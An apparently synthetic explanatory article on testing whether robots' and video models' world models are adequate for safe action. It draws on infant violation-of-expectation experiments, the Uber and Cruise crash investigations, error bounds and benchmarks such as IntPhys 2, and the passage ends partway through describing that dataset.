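# Testing whether embodied AI agents have world models adequate for safe action

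## What a world model is and how infants' expectations are tested

An embodied agent is an AI system that perceives and acts through a body, such as a robot or vehicle, which may be real or simulated. A world model is a learned model that predicts how a scene will change. For a robot, a useful world model takes the robot's own actions into account. Robots in homes and warehouses encounter arrangements of objects that nobody planned for, and a wrong prediction about where an object is, or what will stop it, can cause a collision or a fall. One way to test such predictions is violation of expectation, a method from developmental psychology. Since the 1980s, psychologists have shown infants a possible event and a matched impossible one, and compared how long the infants look at each. Researchers now use versions of this method on video models, world models and robots.

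### World models and policies

Suppose a household robot has to fetch a cup from a kitchen counter. The robot saw the cup when it came in, but a box now blocks the camera's view. The robot is the embodied agent. Its policy is the part that turns observations, such as camera images and joint positions, into actions, such as arm movements. A world model would predict that the cup is still behind the box, that an arm moving straight ahead will hit the box, and that the box may then push the cup off the counter. Some policies use a world model to compare the likely results of several movements before the robot makes one. Others have no separate world model and learn from recorded demonstrations to turn images directly into movements.

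The difference matters in testing because a tester can read and score an explicit world model's predictions. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, did this with V-JEPA, a family of video models that take in part of a video and predict what follows. The models predict a latent representation, which is the numerical code they use internally for an image or video. The tester runs the real later frames through the model's encoder and measures the distance between their code and the predicted one. This distance, the prediction error, serves as a surprise score. These V-JEPA models predicted from past video alone, but a robot choosing how to reach for the cup needs action-conditioned predictions, which change with the action it is about to take.

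A plain vision-language-action model is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction ("bring me the cup") and outputs robot movements. It outputs no predictions for a tester to score. If a cup is hidden behind a box and the robot's arm reaches around the box to grasp it, the network may have some internal record of the hidden cup, or it may only have learned to reach around boxes. The movement looks the same in both cases, so a tester has to search the network's internal states for physical knowledge or infer it from behaviour across many different situations. Psychologists have a similar problem with infants, who cannot report what they expect.

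### The rotating-screen experiment

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget held that young infants do not understand that an object still exists once it is out of sight. His main evidence was that infants under about nine months do not search for a hidden toy, but this may be because they have trouble coordinating the movements. *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985) therefore introduced a test in which infants only had to look.

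Most experiments of this kind begin with familiarisation, in which the infant watches one event several times. In the 1985 study, 21 infants averaging five months and twelve days old watched a wooden screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge. A trial ended when the infant looked away for two seconds, or after 120 seconds of looking. The trials continued until the infant's looking time over three trials in a row fell to half its starting level or less, which took about seven trials on average. Psychologists call this decline in looking habituation.

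The experimenters then placed a yellow box behind the screen and showed the infants two test events in alternation, up to three times each:

- In the possible event the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it at 120 degrees and came back down.
- In the impossible event the screen rose, hid the box and kept going through the full 180 degrees, straight through the space where the box stood. When the screen returned, the box was there again, intact.

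The experimenters created the illusion with a one-way mirror. At 120 degrees they switched the lighting so that the infant saw a second display, identical except that it had no box. They used the same switch during familiarisation, so the slight flicker was not new to the infant at test. Two observers recorded how long the infant looked, watching through peepholes from which they could see the infant but not the events. The parent wore glasses that blocked the view.

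The impossible event used the familiar 180-degree swing, while the possible event used a new 120-degree swing. An infant who watched the screen without considering the box should therefore have looked longer at the possible event. Instead, the infants looked longer at the impossible event on all three pairs of trials, whichever event came first. A difference of that size would arise by chance about four times in 10,000.

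To check whether a longer swing is simply more interesting to watch, Baillargeon and colleagues showed 22 other infants the same movements with the box off to one side, where the screen could not touch it. These infants had no overall preference, although those who saw the 180-degree swing first did look longer at it on the first pair of trials.

The impossible event is surprising only to an observer who expects both that the box is still there and that the screen cannot go through it. A positive result is therefore evidence for both expectations, but a negative result would not have shown which was missing.

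### Five expectations about objects

Later experiments extended the method to other principles. Five of them recur in the tests of machines.

| Principle | What it says | An event that violates it | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | Objects go on existing when out of sight | A screen comes down and the box behind it has gone | The cup is still behind the box |
| Continuity | Objects move along unbroken paths | A toy goes behind one screen and comes out from behind another without crossing the gap | The cup cannot jump to the far end of the counter |
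| Solidity | One solid object cannot pass through another | A ball rolls towards a wall and comes to rest on the far side | The arm cannot go through the box |
| Unchangeableness | Objects keep their shape, size, pattern and colour | A green ball goes behind a narrow screen and a red one comes out | The cup still has its handle on when the box moves |
| Support | Objects fall when nothing holds them up | A hand lets go of a box in midair and the box stays there | A cup pushed off the counter falls |

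The example of the ball and the wall comes from a 1992 experiment that Perez and Feigenson (2022) use to explain solidity. Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998), in *Object individuation in young infants*, treat the existence of a hidden object and the persistence of its properties as separate things to test. Infants respond to the two at different ages, which supports the distinction. According to the review by Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, infants of two and a half months already react when an object passes from behind one screen to behind another without appearing in the gap between them. They do not react to a change in a hidden object's pattern before seven and a half months, or to a change in its colour before eleven and a half months.

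Infants learn about support in steps, and some of the rules they form along the way are wrong. By about six and a half months, they expect a box to stay up if at least half of its bottom surface rests on something. At seven and a half months, they look longer when a box balances on a narrow base under its middle third, even though this is physically possible. They don't take account of how a lopsided object is distributed over its support until about thirteen months. Longer looking thus reveals the rule an infant has, whether or not the rule is true. The equivalent error in a machine is a false alarm, in which the system flags a normal event as a violation.

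### What longer looking shows

Whether longer looking reveals knowledge of objects at all has been in dispute for decades. Infants often prefer what is new, but when they have not finished taking something in they may prefer what is familiar. In the rotating-screen experiment the impossible event was also the one with the familiar swing. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, put the objection into a formula:

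looking time = L ± S ± B ± P

Here L is the infant's general level of looking, S is the effect of a change in the screen's swing since familiarisation, and B is the effect of the box appearing or disappearing. S and B are each added if there was a change and subtracted if there was none. P is the effect of impossibility, added for an impossible event and subtracted for a possible one. After familiarisation with the 180-degree swing and no box, the formula gives L − S + B + P for the impossible event and L + S + B − P for the possible one, a difference of 2(P − S). This difference can be positive because infants react to impossibility, or because P is zero and they prefer the familiar swing, making S negative. The two original test events alone cannot separate these explanations.

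Bogartz and colleagues therefore habituated 36 infants, twelve to each of three events, and tested them all on four events. Impossibility explained almost none of the variation in looking time (p = 0.92), even with the novelty terms removed from the analysis (p = 0.86). The twelve infants given the original familiarisation looked on average for 13.9 seconds at the impossible event and 18.7 seconds at the possible one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Five of these twelve showed the 1985 pattern, which Bogartz and colleagues attributed to a preference for the familiar swing. This explanation is weaker than the rest of their argument because they had sorted the infants by how long they looked at the same test events. In a second experiment with 52 infants, those given fewer familiarisation trials were more likely to prefer the familiar swing, as the objection predicts.

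The 1985 control is evidence against this explanation. With the box out of the way, neither event is impossible, so P cancels out and the predicted difference is −2S. A preference for the familiar swing should have made those infants look longer at the 180-degree event too, but overall they did not. The control is also evidence against Rivera, Wakeley and Langer's 1999 proposal that infants like the larger swing because it contains more motion. Bogartz and colleagues found no support for that proposal either. During habituation, the infants in their study watched the plain 180-degree swing for almost the same total time as the 120-degree one.

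Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, repeated the experiment with younger infants. At three and a half months, those who habituated quickly looked longer at the impossible event, and those who never habituated looked equally long at the possible and impossible events. Margoni and colleagues point out that if infants preferred to look at events they had not finished processing, the results would be the reverse.

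Their review, of which Baillargeon is a co-author, openly takes the side that infants have expectations. It also states that longer looking at an impossible event is never enough on its own, and it sorts the controls that psychologists have added into three types:

- **No-expectation controls** keep the eye-catching feature and remove the violation. Infants of four and a half months looked longer when a hand released a box in midair and the box stayed put. They looked equally at the two positions when the hand kept hold of the box.
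- **Shallow-expectation controls** test whether a simpler expectation would give the same result. Nine-month-olds looked longer when a person gave two items to one puppet and none to another. They looked equally when the person lifted covers to show the same unequal piles already in place, so they were not merely expecting equal piles.
- **Conceptual-variation controls** change a fact that matters to the explanation. Six-month-olds reacted when an inert box vanished from behind one of two overlapping screens. They did not react if they had seen the box move by itself, presumably because it could have slipped behind the other screen.

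Some studies drop familiarisation, so earlier trials cannot create a preference that affects the results. Others give infants a hint at how a surprising event could happen. Infants of five and a half months looked longer when a tall toy rabbit passed behind a screen without appearing in its high window, but the effect disappeared if they had first seen two such rabbits.

On this account, an infant first detects a violation, then continues processing the scene, and sometimes finds an explanation. Looking time mostly reflects this processing. An infant who looks equally long at expected and unexpected events may therefore have missed the violation or explained it. Looking time can also indicate only whether an infant detected a violation, not how surprising it was, and Margoni and colleagues warn against using it to rank violations.

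The broadest evidence on the dispute is a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 1,899 infants, *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024). It measured the effect of unexpectedness as looking time at the first unexpected test event minus looking time at the first expected one, and the effect of visual novelty as looking time at the first expected test event minus looking time on the last familiarisation trial. Unexpectedness added 2.1 seconds of looking (0.29 standard deviations) and novelty added 1.7 seconds (0.24 standard deviations). Both effects are small, and they do not differ reliably in size. The novelty effect was larger in studies that used habituation, while the unexpectedness effect was smaller in older infants. That pattern is hard to reconcile with the view that novelty alone explains how long infants look.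 One of two statistical checks suggested that weak or negative results on unexpectedness had gone unpublished, so the true effect of unexpectedness may be smaller.

Paulus (2022) argued that psychologists should give up the method, even with its controls, and Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defended it. The well-controlled experiments make a strong case that infants hold expectations about objects, but the rotating screen alone is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Researchers who apply the method to machines face the same rival explanations, because an impossible video may also look more unusual than a possible one.

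### From infants to machines

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, produced an early plan to use the infant findings as a yardstick for AI. In *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper*, which set out ideas but did not invite bids, Gunning (2018) argued that AI systems lacked the background knowledge that lets people behave sensibly in unfamiliar situations. One proposed remedy was to build models that learn about objects, agents and places as a child does. Gunning based the tests on the milestones that psychologists had charted from birth to 18 months. The 1985 experiment was among the sources for solidity. Researchers at DeepMind had already tried the infant method on a model of their own.

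Gunning proposed exams at three levels. At the lowest level, a model would watch the kinds of scenes that infants had watched and produce a measurable surprise signal, which could be compared directly with the infants' results. At the next, it would meet a new object, agent or place and have to learn its properties. At the highest, it would have to solve a problem. The comparison with infants can only be coarse, because looking times do not rank one violation above another. A prediction error is also narrower than a long look. It can show that something did not fit, which corresponds to detection in the infant, but it includes no search for an explanation.

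Of the four uses the paper lists for machine common sense, the one most relevant to embodied agents is a service that could check whether any AI system's actions and decisions are reasonable and safe, "especially in novel situations". For the robot in the kitchen, such a check might stop the arm before it pushed the box into a cup the camera could no longer see. Gunning proposed no exam for this use. The exams compare a model with a child, so passing them would not show how well the model would catch a robot's mistakes.

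## Deciding what a robot must predict correctly to act safely

The predictions a robot must get right depend on its job and on what could go wrong during it, so a model could pass every exam in Gunning's plan and still be unfit to guide an arm across a kitchen. A tester therefore has to decide what the model must predict correctly before building any scenes.

### Adequate for what

A world model is adequate only for a stated task, a set of actions, a range of conditions and a level of harm that people will tolerate. For example, the robot's task might be to fetch a cup from the counter, moving its arm at up to half a metre per second. The kitchen may be cluttered, and people and pets may walk through it. The robot is allowed to break at most one cup in 1,000 fetches and to hit a person at most once in ten million. The model is adequate if a robot that plans with it stays within those limits.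 If the robot has to fetch a pan of hot oil instead, or moves its arm twice as fast, the same model may no longer be adequate.

Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Viable World Models*, take a similar view. They start from a query, which consists of an intervention, a task and a standard of correctness. To answer a query about grasping, a model may need to represent contact and friction, while for one about pouring it may need the volume of liquid that moves from one glass to the other. The right model, in their view, is the simplest one that keeps every distinction that could change the answer, so it often doesn't need photographic realism.

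A world model can be accurate enough for a robot to complete its task but not to do so safely. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, point out that two histories may lead to the same predicted reward but differ in a fact that determines which action is safe. Suppose a robot is fetching a cup from a counter where a cat is asleep behind a box. The cat affects which movements are safe but not whether the robot gets the cup, so a model trained only on successful fetches may not keep track of it.

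### Working back from the harm

The tester starts with the possible harms. For each one, the tester identifies the prediction that would prevent it, then builds a scene that tests whether a model gets that prediction right. Two road accidents with detailed investigation reports show how this works.

#### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle, a Volvo fitted with the company's experimental driving system, killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found from the system's records that the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and reported no faults.

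The system sorted each object into a class: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It gave most classes a typical goal, such as travelling along the lane, and predicted a path from that goal and the object's earlier positions. When the class changed, the system stopped using the earlier positions. An object classed as "other" had no goal, and the system treated it as stationary. It classified the woman as follows:

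| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
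| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully on its path |

Each time Uber's system reclassified the woman, it discarded the evidence that she was moving sideways across the road. It needed to predict that an object would still be the same object a fraction of a second later, in almost the same place, whatever its label. The woman was in the sensors' view throughout, so a test using only hidden objects would not have exposed the fault. Uber later changed the system to keep an object's history when its class changes. The NTSB also found that the design did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

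The system never predicted the woman's path correctly. It recognised 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent, but it did not brake hard. Uber was worried about needless emergency stops, so the system delayed hard braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. After that second, it could brake hard only if doing so would still prevent the crash. The operator had been looking down, with a television show streaming on her phone, and the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. Volvo later simulated its own emergency braking, which was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving. With ideal sensors, Volvo's system would have begun braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement. A test of the world model alone would have missed these limits on braking.

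#### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then moved off with her underneath. Cruise (2024) published an investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and its published analysis has many redactions. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combines the timelines from the two documents and advises readers to assume that both present Cruise as favourably as possible.

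Before the first collision, the taxi's system was tracking both the woman and the Nissan correctly. The paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either path would conflict with the taxi's. It lacked the expectation of solidity, which is that two solid bodies will collide if they reach the same place at the same time. The collision may then send one of them onto a new path.

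The Nissan hit the woman 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. Within a second of the first collision, the taxi's system began to lose track of her, and it last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before its own impact. The taxi braked only because it had detected something unidentified in the road ahead, and braking cut its speed from 19.1 to 18.6 miles per hour. Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in the lane, would have avoided contact, but judged that a human driver would probably not have reacted in time.

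After an impact, the system used the object's last tracked position to work out which side of the taxi the object had hit. At the time of this collision, the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only the woman's raised leg, and the tracked position was wrong, so the system recorded a side impact. It would have made an emergency stop for a frontal impact, but it was programmed to pull over into the outermost lane after a side impact. The taxi was already in that lane, but the lane's edge was mislabelled on its map. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the taxi moved off and dragged her for about 20 feet.

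A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs the whole time, but the system detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them. The taxi stopped because of a mismatch in the rotation of its wheels, which the system treated as a vehicle malfunction. Koopman describes the taxi's behaviour as consistent with "forgetting" a pedestrian. The system needed object permanence, the expectation that a person is still there after detection fails. It had tracked the woman for more than half a minute and lost her a few feet from the bumper, so she had to be close by, possibly under the taxi. Exponent found that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

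Each of these failures can become a test item, as can the hazard in the kitchen:

| Hazard | Prediction that would avert it | Test item |
|---|---|---|
| A car hits someone crossing the road | A moving object keeps moving when its class changes | Replay one crossing with and without changes of class, and compare the predicted paths |
| A nearby crash throws someone into the car's lane | Two road users on crossing paths may collide, and either may end up in the lane | Put two tracked objects on a collision course, and check whether the predictions include the collision |
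| A car moves off with a person underneath | A person who drops out of view at the bumper is still there | Make a dummy drop below the sensors' view, and check whether the model predicts empty space under the car |
| An arm pushes a box into a hidden cup | The cup is still behind the box | Hide the cup behind the box, remove the box to reveal the cup or an empty space, and compare the surprise scores |

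The kitchen item has the same form as an infant experiment. The dummy test also works on a car whose predictions the tester cannot read, because the tester can watch whether the car moves.

### From prediction error to collision risk

Once the tester has the items, they have to decide how much error to accept. A short derivation links the error at each step to the risk of the whole movement.

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. If a model gives the box a 3% chance of tipping in the next step, the true chance is 3.2%, and no other event has a larger gap, the distance is 0.002. Suppose the distance is at most *e* in every state the robot visits, for the action it takes there, and the robot plans *H* steps ahead.

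1. Start the real world and the model in the same state, with the same rule for choosing actions.
2. Because the distance is at most *e*, it is possible to pair the two random outcomes so that they differ with probability at most *e*.
3. If they agree, the robot is in the same state in both and takes the same action, so the same reasoning applies to the next step.
4. Over *H* steps, the chance that the two ever differ is therefore at most *H* × *e*.
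5. If they never differ, a collision happens in both or in neither.

This gives the bound:

true collision probability ≤ predicted collision probability + *H* × *e*

With *e* = 0.002, *H* = 50 and a predicted risk of 1%, the true risk could be as high as 11%. For model error to add at most 0.1 percentage points over those 50 steps, *e* would have to be no more than 0.00002. The bound describes the worst case, in which every error is a collision the model failed to predict. Planning can bring a robot closer to that case, because a planner that searches for the movement with the lowest predicted risk tends to pick one whose risk the model underestimates.

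Results of this kind are well established. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites Kearns and Singh's "simulation lemma" of 2002, which relates one-step error to the value of a plan, and a 2003 result by Kakade and colleagues that uses total variation. It also derives a bound based on distance, which is useful because total variation treats a near miss as a complete error. A model that is certain a cup will stop at 10.0 centimetres, when it will certainly stop at 10.1, has a total variation distance of 1. In the distance-based version, the error after *n* steps is at most

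Δ × (1 + *K* + *K*² + … + *K*ⁿ⁻¹)

where Δ is the error in one step and *K* is the most by which a step can multiply a small difference between two states. With an error of one millimetre per step and *K* = 1, the limit after 50 steps is five centimetres. With *K* = 1.1, it is about 1.2 metres. Small errors can grow like this when a tall object is close to tipping over.

#### Why an average is not enough

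The bound requires a small error in the states that the robot reaches, but a test usually reports an average over many scenes, most of them ordinary. Suppose a model's error is 0.001 in 999 scenes out of 1,000 and 1 in the remaining scene, where a person is lying behind the counter. The average is almost exactly 0.002, the figure used above, but in that scene the bound allows a collision probability of 100%, whatever the model predicts. The average limits the risk only across the same mixture of scenes, so it gives no guarantee for a home where someone often lies on the floor.

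It also matters whether a prediction starts from a real state or from one the model generated. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) distinguishes the errors in these two cases and calls the second kind "hallucinated." A planner that looks 50 steps ahead feeds each prediction back into the model to get the next one, so a test that always predicts a single step from a real camera frame covers only the first of those steps.

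### What a clean record shows

A robot may also complete all its trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives an upper 95% confidence limit of about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 trials without a failure, the rate could still be 3%, and lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 such trials.

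The trials must be independent and resemble the situations that the claim covers. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, and the NTSB's summary of its earlier incidents includes no case of a car hitting a pedestrian. At face value, that record is consistent with a rate of up to six such collisions in 100,000 trips. But the relevant rate was for people crossing mid-block at night, and few of those trips can have included such a crossing.

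Cruise described its accident as the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. By the rule of three, five million miles without a pedestrian injury would be consistent with a rate of up to 0.6 injuries per million miles, if every mile counted as an independent trial of the same system. But those miles barely tested what the taxi would do with someone underneath it. Running 300 varied trials with a dummy would be more informative about that than millions of ordinary miles, though even if all 300 went well, the failure rate in such situations could still be 1%.

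### Scenes that look alike until the robot acts

A tester can set up a scene correctly and still not give the model enough information to predict the result. Thorpe and colleagues argue that this problem is built into models trained to predict observations such as camera frames. A full cereal box and an empty one can look identical in every frame, but when an arm pushes them at the same height, one may slide while the other tips over.

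They tested this in simulated scenes that kept the appearance fixed, or nearly so, while the physics varied:

- GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, saw pictures of a ball on a ramp above various targets. Even when the prompt stated that an aluminium ball would hit a cup full of water, the model often answered that the cup might tip over, when in the simulation it did.
- LTX-2, a video generator, received the first frame and a description of the ball knocking over the cup. In the video it produced, neither the ball nor the cup moved correctly on contact.
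- V-JEPA 2-AC, an action-conditioned version of V-JEPA, planned how a robot arm should push a wall. It chose movements whose predicted latent representation was closest to that of the goal. When the simulated wall became concrete, the planned movement did not reliably adapt.

These tests are weak evidence of how often such models fail, because they cover only a few scenes and give examples instead of success rates. Some of the hedged answers may also have been reasonable. For example, two jelly walls slid instead of toppling because friction was low, but the listed contents of the prompts do not include friction. A model that lacks a decisive fact should give a conditional answer, as Thorpe and colleagues recommend.

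Even without these results, if two objects look the same in every recording, a model cannot learn to tell them apart by watching more recordings. It is less clear how often this happens in practice, since the way a person lifts a box often shows how heavy it is. Thorpe and colleagues accept that a model can recover hidden properties if it has suitable interventions or strong prior knowledge of physics. In one of their demonstrations, a robot makes a fixed test pour, estimates the liquid's viscosity from the flow, and then plans the real pour. A test item can similarly present a robot with two identical-looking boxes of different weights. The robot's predictions should be uncertain before it nudges the boxes and different for each box afterwards.

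### Plausible, controllable and actionable

The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026) sorts claims about world models into three levels, each with its own test.

A **plausible** model predicts a future that fits what it has observed and preserves the relevant structure, such as where objects are and whether they can pass through each other. An open-loop test, which scores predictions without letting the robot act on them, is enough to check this. The survey recommends reporting the error at each distance into the future, because a single overall score doesn't show when predictions begin to drift.

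A **controllable** model also predicts how the future changes with the robot's action. If pushing the box and lifting it have different results, the predictions must differ too, and the difference must match real results that the model did not see in training. Recorded actions are not enough to establish this, because something the recordings don't capture may have influenced both the action and the outcome. For example, if the people demonstrating a task moved slowly whenever a shelf was wobbly, a model trained on those recordings could learn that slow movements make things fall.

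A model is **actionable** if its predictions change a decision and improve a measured result, such as the number of collisions, compared with the same controller and computing budget without those predictions. Showing this usually requires a closed-loop test, in which the robot's actions affect what happens next.

Even an actionable model may be inadequate for safe action. If its predictions cut a robot's collision rate from 5% to 4%, the model passes the test for the highest level, but the robot still hits something once in every 25 attempts. The levels describe what kind of use the evidence supports, while adequacy also requires a limit on harm. Wang, Cheng and colleagues add that success at a task does not prove that a model meets the lower levels. A robot might fetch cups reliably without correctly predicting what is behind the box, because there is usually nothing there.

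### Hazards that nobody listed

An obvious objection to this procedure is that nobody can list every hazard. Those who raise it argue that developers should aim for broad predictive skill, because a model that predicts most physical events well should also handle the ones developers failed to imagine. Thorpe and colleagues concede that richer models may be more robust and transfer better to new tasks, although they are harder to estimate and validate.

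The two accidents support the objection. Uber's designers made no allowance for people crossing away from crosswalks. According to Koopman's account of the investigation, Cruise staff dismissed tracking a pedestrian through a collision like the one in San Francisco as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". A hazard list written by the same people would probably have left out that kind of collision.

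But broad skill still has to be measured, and an average score over many scenes can hide complete failure in the rare ones. A list of required predictions also covers more cases than a list of accidents. The taxi can be required to predict that a person who has just left its path may re-enter it, even if nobody has imagined a Nissan throwing a pedestrian across a lane. The same requirement covers a case Koopman raises, in which the pedestrian sees the Nissan coming and runs back.

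The disagreement is largely about whether skill in ordinary scenes carries over to unusual ones, which a tester can measure. People outside the design team can write some of the test items and keep them from the developers until the model is finished. If the model does well on the listed hazards but badly on the hidden items, its skill has not carried over, and the list was too narrow to reveal the problem.

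## Building matched possible and impossible scenes

The simplest way to build the test with the cup and the box is to make a matched pair of videos, identical except that one contains a physical violation. In both videos, a hand puts the cup behind the box and later lifts the box away. The cup is still there in the first video and gone in the second. A model might give the second video a higher surprise score only because counters in its training videos usually had things on them. It would then pass the test without predicting that this cup would still be there.

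### Two contexts and two outcomes

The solution is to make two more videos in which the hand puts nothing behind the box. In these, an empty space is the possible ending and a cup is the impossible one. *IntPhys 2019* (Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2018) used this design for IntPhys, an early set of test videos for machines. In one type of scene, a screen rises and completely hides one or two objects, then comes down to show one or two objects. The two videos in which the number stays the same are possible, and the two in which it changes are impossible. Together, the possible videos contain exactly the same frames as the impossible ones, combined differently, so no single frame shows whether a video is possible.

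Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, kept the design for a harder set of videos made at Meta. In their example, a silver ball rolls down a path that may have a brick on it:

| | Ball changes course | Ball rolls straight on |
|---|---|---|
| Brick on the path | Possible | Impossible |
| No brick | Impossible | Possible |

The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of matched pairs in which the impossible video gets the higher surprise score. Guessing gives 50%. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.8 whenever the ball changes course and 0.5 whenever it rolls straight on, whether or not a brick is in the way. Its accuracy is 50%, because it is right about the pair without the brick, where changing course is impossible, and wrong about the pair with the brick, where rolling straight on is impossible.

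The same holds for any score that adds one amount for the context and another for the outcome. Let *c* be the amount for the brick, *t* for a change of course and *s* for rolling straight on. With the brick, the impossible video's score minus the possible one's is

(*c* + *s*) − (*c* + *t*) = *s* − *t*

Without the brick, the difference is *t* − *s*. Unless both differences are zero, one is positive and the other negative, so the model gets one pair right and one wrong. It can do better only if its reaction to the ball's path depends on whether there is a brick.

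*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) uses a stricter rule that makes the failure more obvious. An *IntPhys 2* scene counts as correct only if the model scores both possible videos as more plausible than both impossible ones. A model that just gives one path lower scores gets every scene wrong, because one of its two higher-scoring videos is always impossible. Random scoring gets one scene in six right.

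### Visible and hidden violations

The four-video design still leaves a shortcut when the violation happens in plain view. If one object becomes two, only the impossible videos contain a jump between neighbouring frames, so a program could score 100% just by detecting sudden changes. If the change happens behind a raised screen, no frame shows the jump, and the viewer has to remember what was there before.

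IntPhys includes both visible and hidden changes, one to three objects, and three levels of movement, which makes 18 scenarios for each principle. At the hardest level, a second violation undoes the first. For example, an object might be absent at the start, present in the middle and absent again at the end, so comparing the first and last frames does not reveal the violation. One simple network that Riochet and colleagues trained misjudged 7% of the object-permanence sets with visible changes and 52% of those with hidden ones.

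IntPhys 2 uses only scenes in which something blocks the view. This gives better control, but it leaves out failures like the one in Tempe, which involved no hidden object. A tester needs both kinds of scene and should report the results for each separately.

How long an object is hidden also matters. IntPhys 2 includes longer occlusions than IntPhys and two other datasets that Bordes and colleagues compared it with. Some models work on clips too short to span them. In the best setting Bordes and colleagues found for one V-JEPA model, each clip lasted less than three seconds, which they say makes most of the IntPhys 2 videos impossible to judge. If the object disappeared before the clip began, the model lacked the information it needed, so a wrong answer is little evidence of whether it expects hidden objects to persist. Making the same scene with occlusions of one, three and ten seconds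 would show at which length the predictions fail. A robot working near someone crouching behind a counter may need to remember that person for minutes.

### Cameras, real objects and unpublished answers

Objects go out of view when a robot turns its camera away. IntPhys 2 therefore has scenes in which the camera passes behind a wall and returns to where it started. In its fixed-camera scenes, a rotating cup, a rising hot-air balloon or a lifted sheet of fabric hides the object. Bordes and colleagues chose these coverings because they thought the artificial walls in IntPhys had made the videos harder for people to judge.

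Most of these datasets come from simulators, which can repeat a scene almost exactly while changing one thing. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) points out that rendering a whole video in one program also avoids the visible joins that can appear when someone edits two clips together. But simulated scenes may not capture the complexity of real ones.

InfLevel (Weihs and colleagues, 2022) contains videos of real objects. Its pairs are closely matched apart from slight differences in lighting, according to *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025). For two of its three principles, an introductory clip shows how the experimenters have altered a container, for instance by removing the bottom of a cup. The alteration is invisible in the main clip, so a model must retain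 the introduction to tell which ending is possible.

Developers also have to keep the tests separate from the training data. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) explains that IntPhys supplies only possible videos for training because a model trained on impossible ones could learn to recognise them by some statistical feature unrelated to physics. Riochet and colleagues also withheld the answers to the test videos, so developers had to submit their scores to a website. Withholding answers gives less protection when the videos are public, because a model that learns by predicting video can train on them without the answers.

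### From IntPhys to IntPhys 2

Riochet and colleagues presented IntPhys as the first evaluation for DARPA's Machine Common Sense project, which Gunning's concept paper describes. In *Probing Physics Knowledge Using Tools from Developmental Psychology* (2018), Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind also used computer-generated scenes modelled on infant experiments. Their dataset had 10,000 test pairs covering persistence, unchangeableness, continuity, solidity and containment. Riochet and colleagues judged from its sample videos that their own sets were better matched at the pixel level. Piloto and colleagues followed their 2018 dataset with Physical Concepts in 2022.

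| Dataset | Type of video | Principles tested | Main point about the matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys (2018) | Rendered, simple scenes | Permanence, shape constancy, continuity | Sets of four made from identical frames |
| Physical Concepts (2022) | Rendered, 15 frames each | Include continuity, unchangeableness and inertia | Matched pairs in very short clips |
| InfLevel (2022) | Filmed | Permanence, solidity, gravity | Close pairs, but two principles need the introductory clip |
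| GRASP (2024) | Rendered, little variety of scene | Ten, including support and collision | Designed for judging single videos, so pairs contain unintended cues |
| IntPhys 2 (2025) | Rendered, realistic, fixed and moving cameras | Permanence, immutability, continuity, solidity | Sets of four with long occlusions |

X-VoE, a rendered dataset that Dai and colleagues published in 2023, also tests whether a model can explain events. Some of its scenes make sense only if the viewer infers what happened behind a screen, as in the infant experiment with the two tall rabbits.

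Dasgupta, Duan and colleagues made 25,000 pairs of videos about support, occlusion, containment, collision and barriers for *A Benchmark for Modeling Violation-of-Expectation in Physical Reasoning Across Event Categories* (2021). Every video comes with the facts that determine the outcome, such as the heights of an object and its container. A tester can use these to check whether a model fails only when, say, the two heights are nearly equal.

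#### The contents of IntPhys 2

IntPhys 2 has 1,416 videos, each about ten seconds long. Its four principles are permanence, immutability (another name for unchangeableness), continuity and solidity. Bordes and colleagues divided the videos into three splits:

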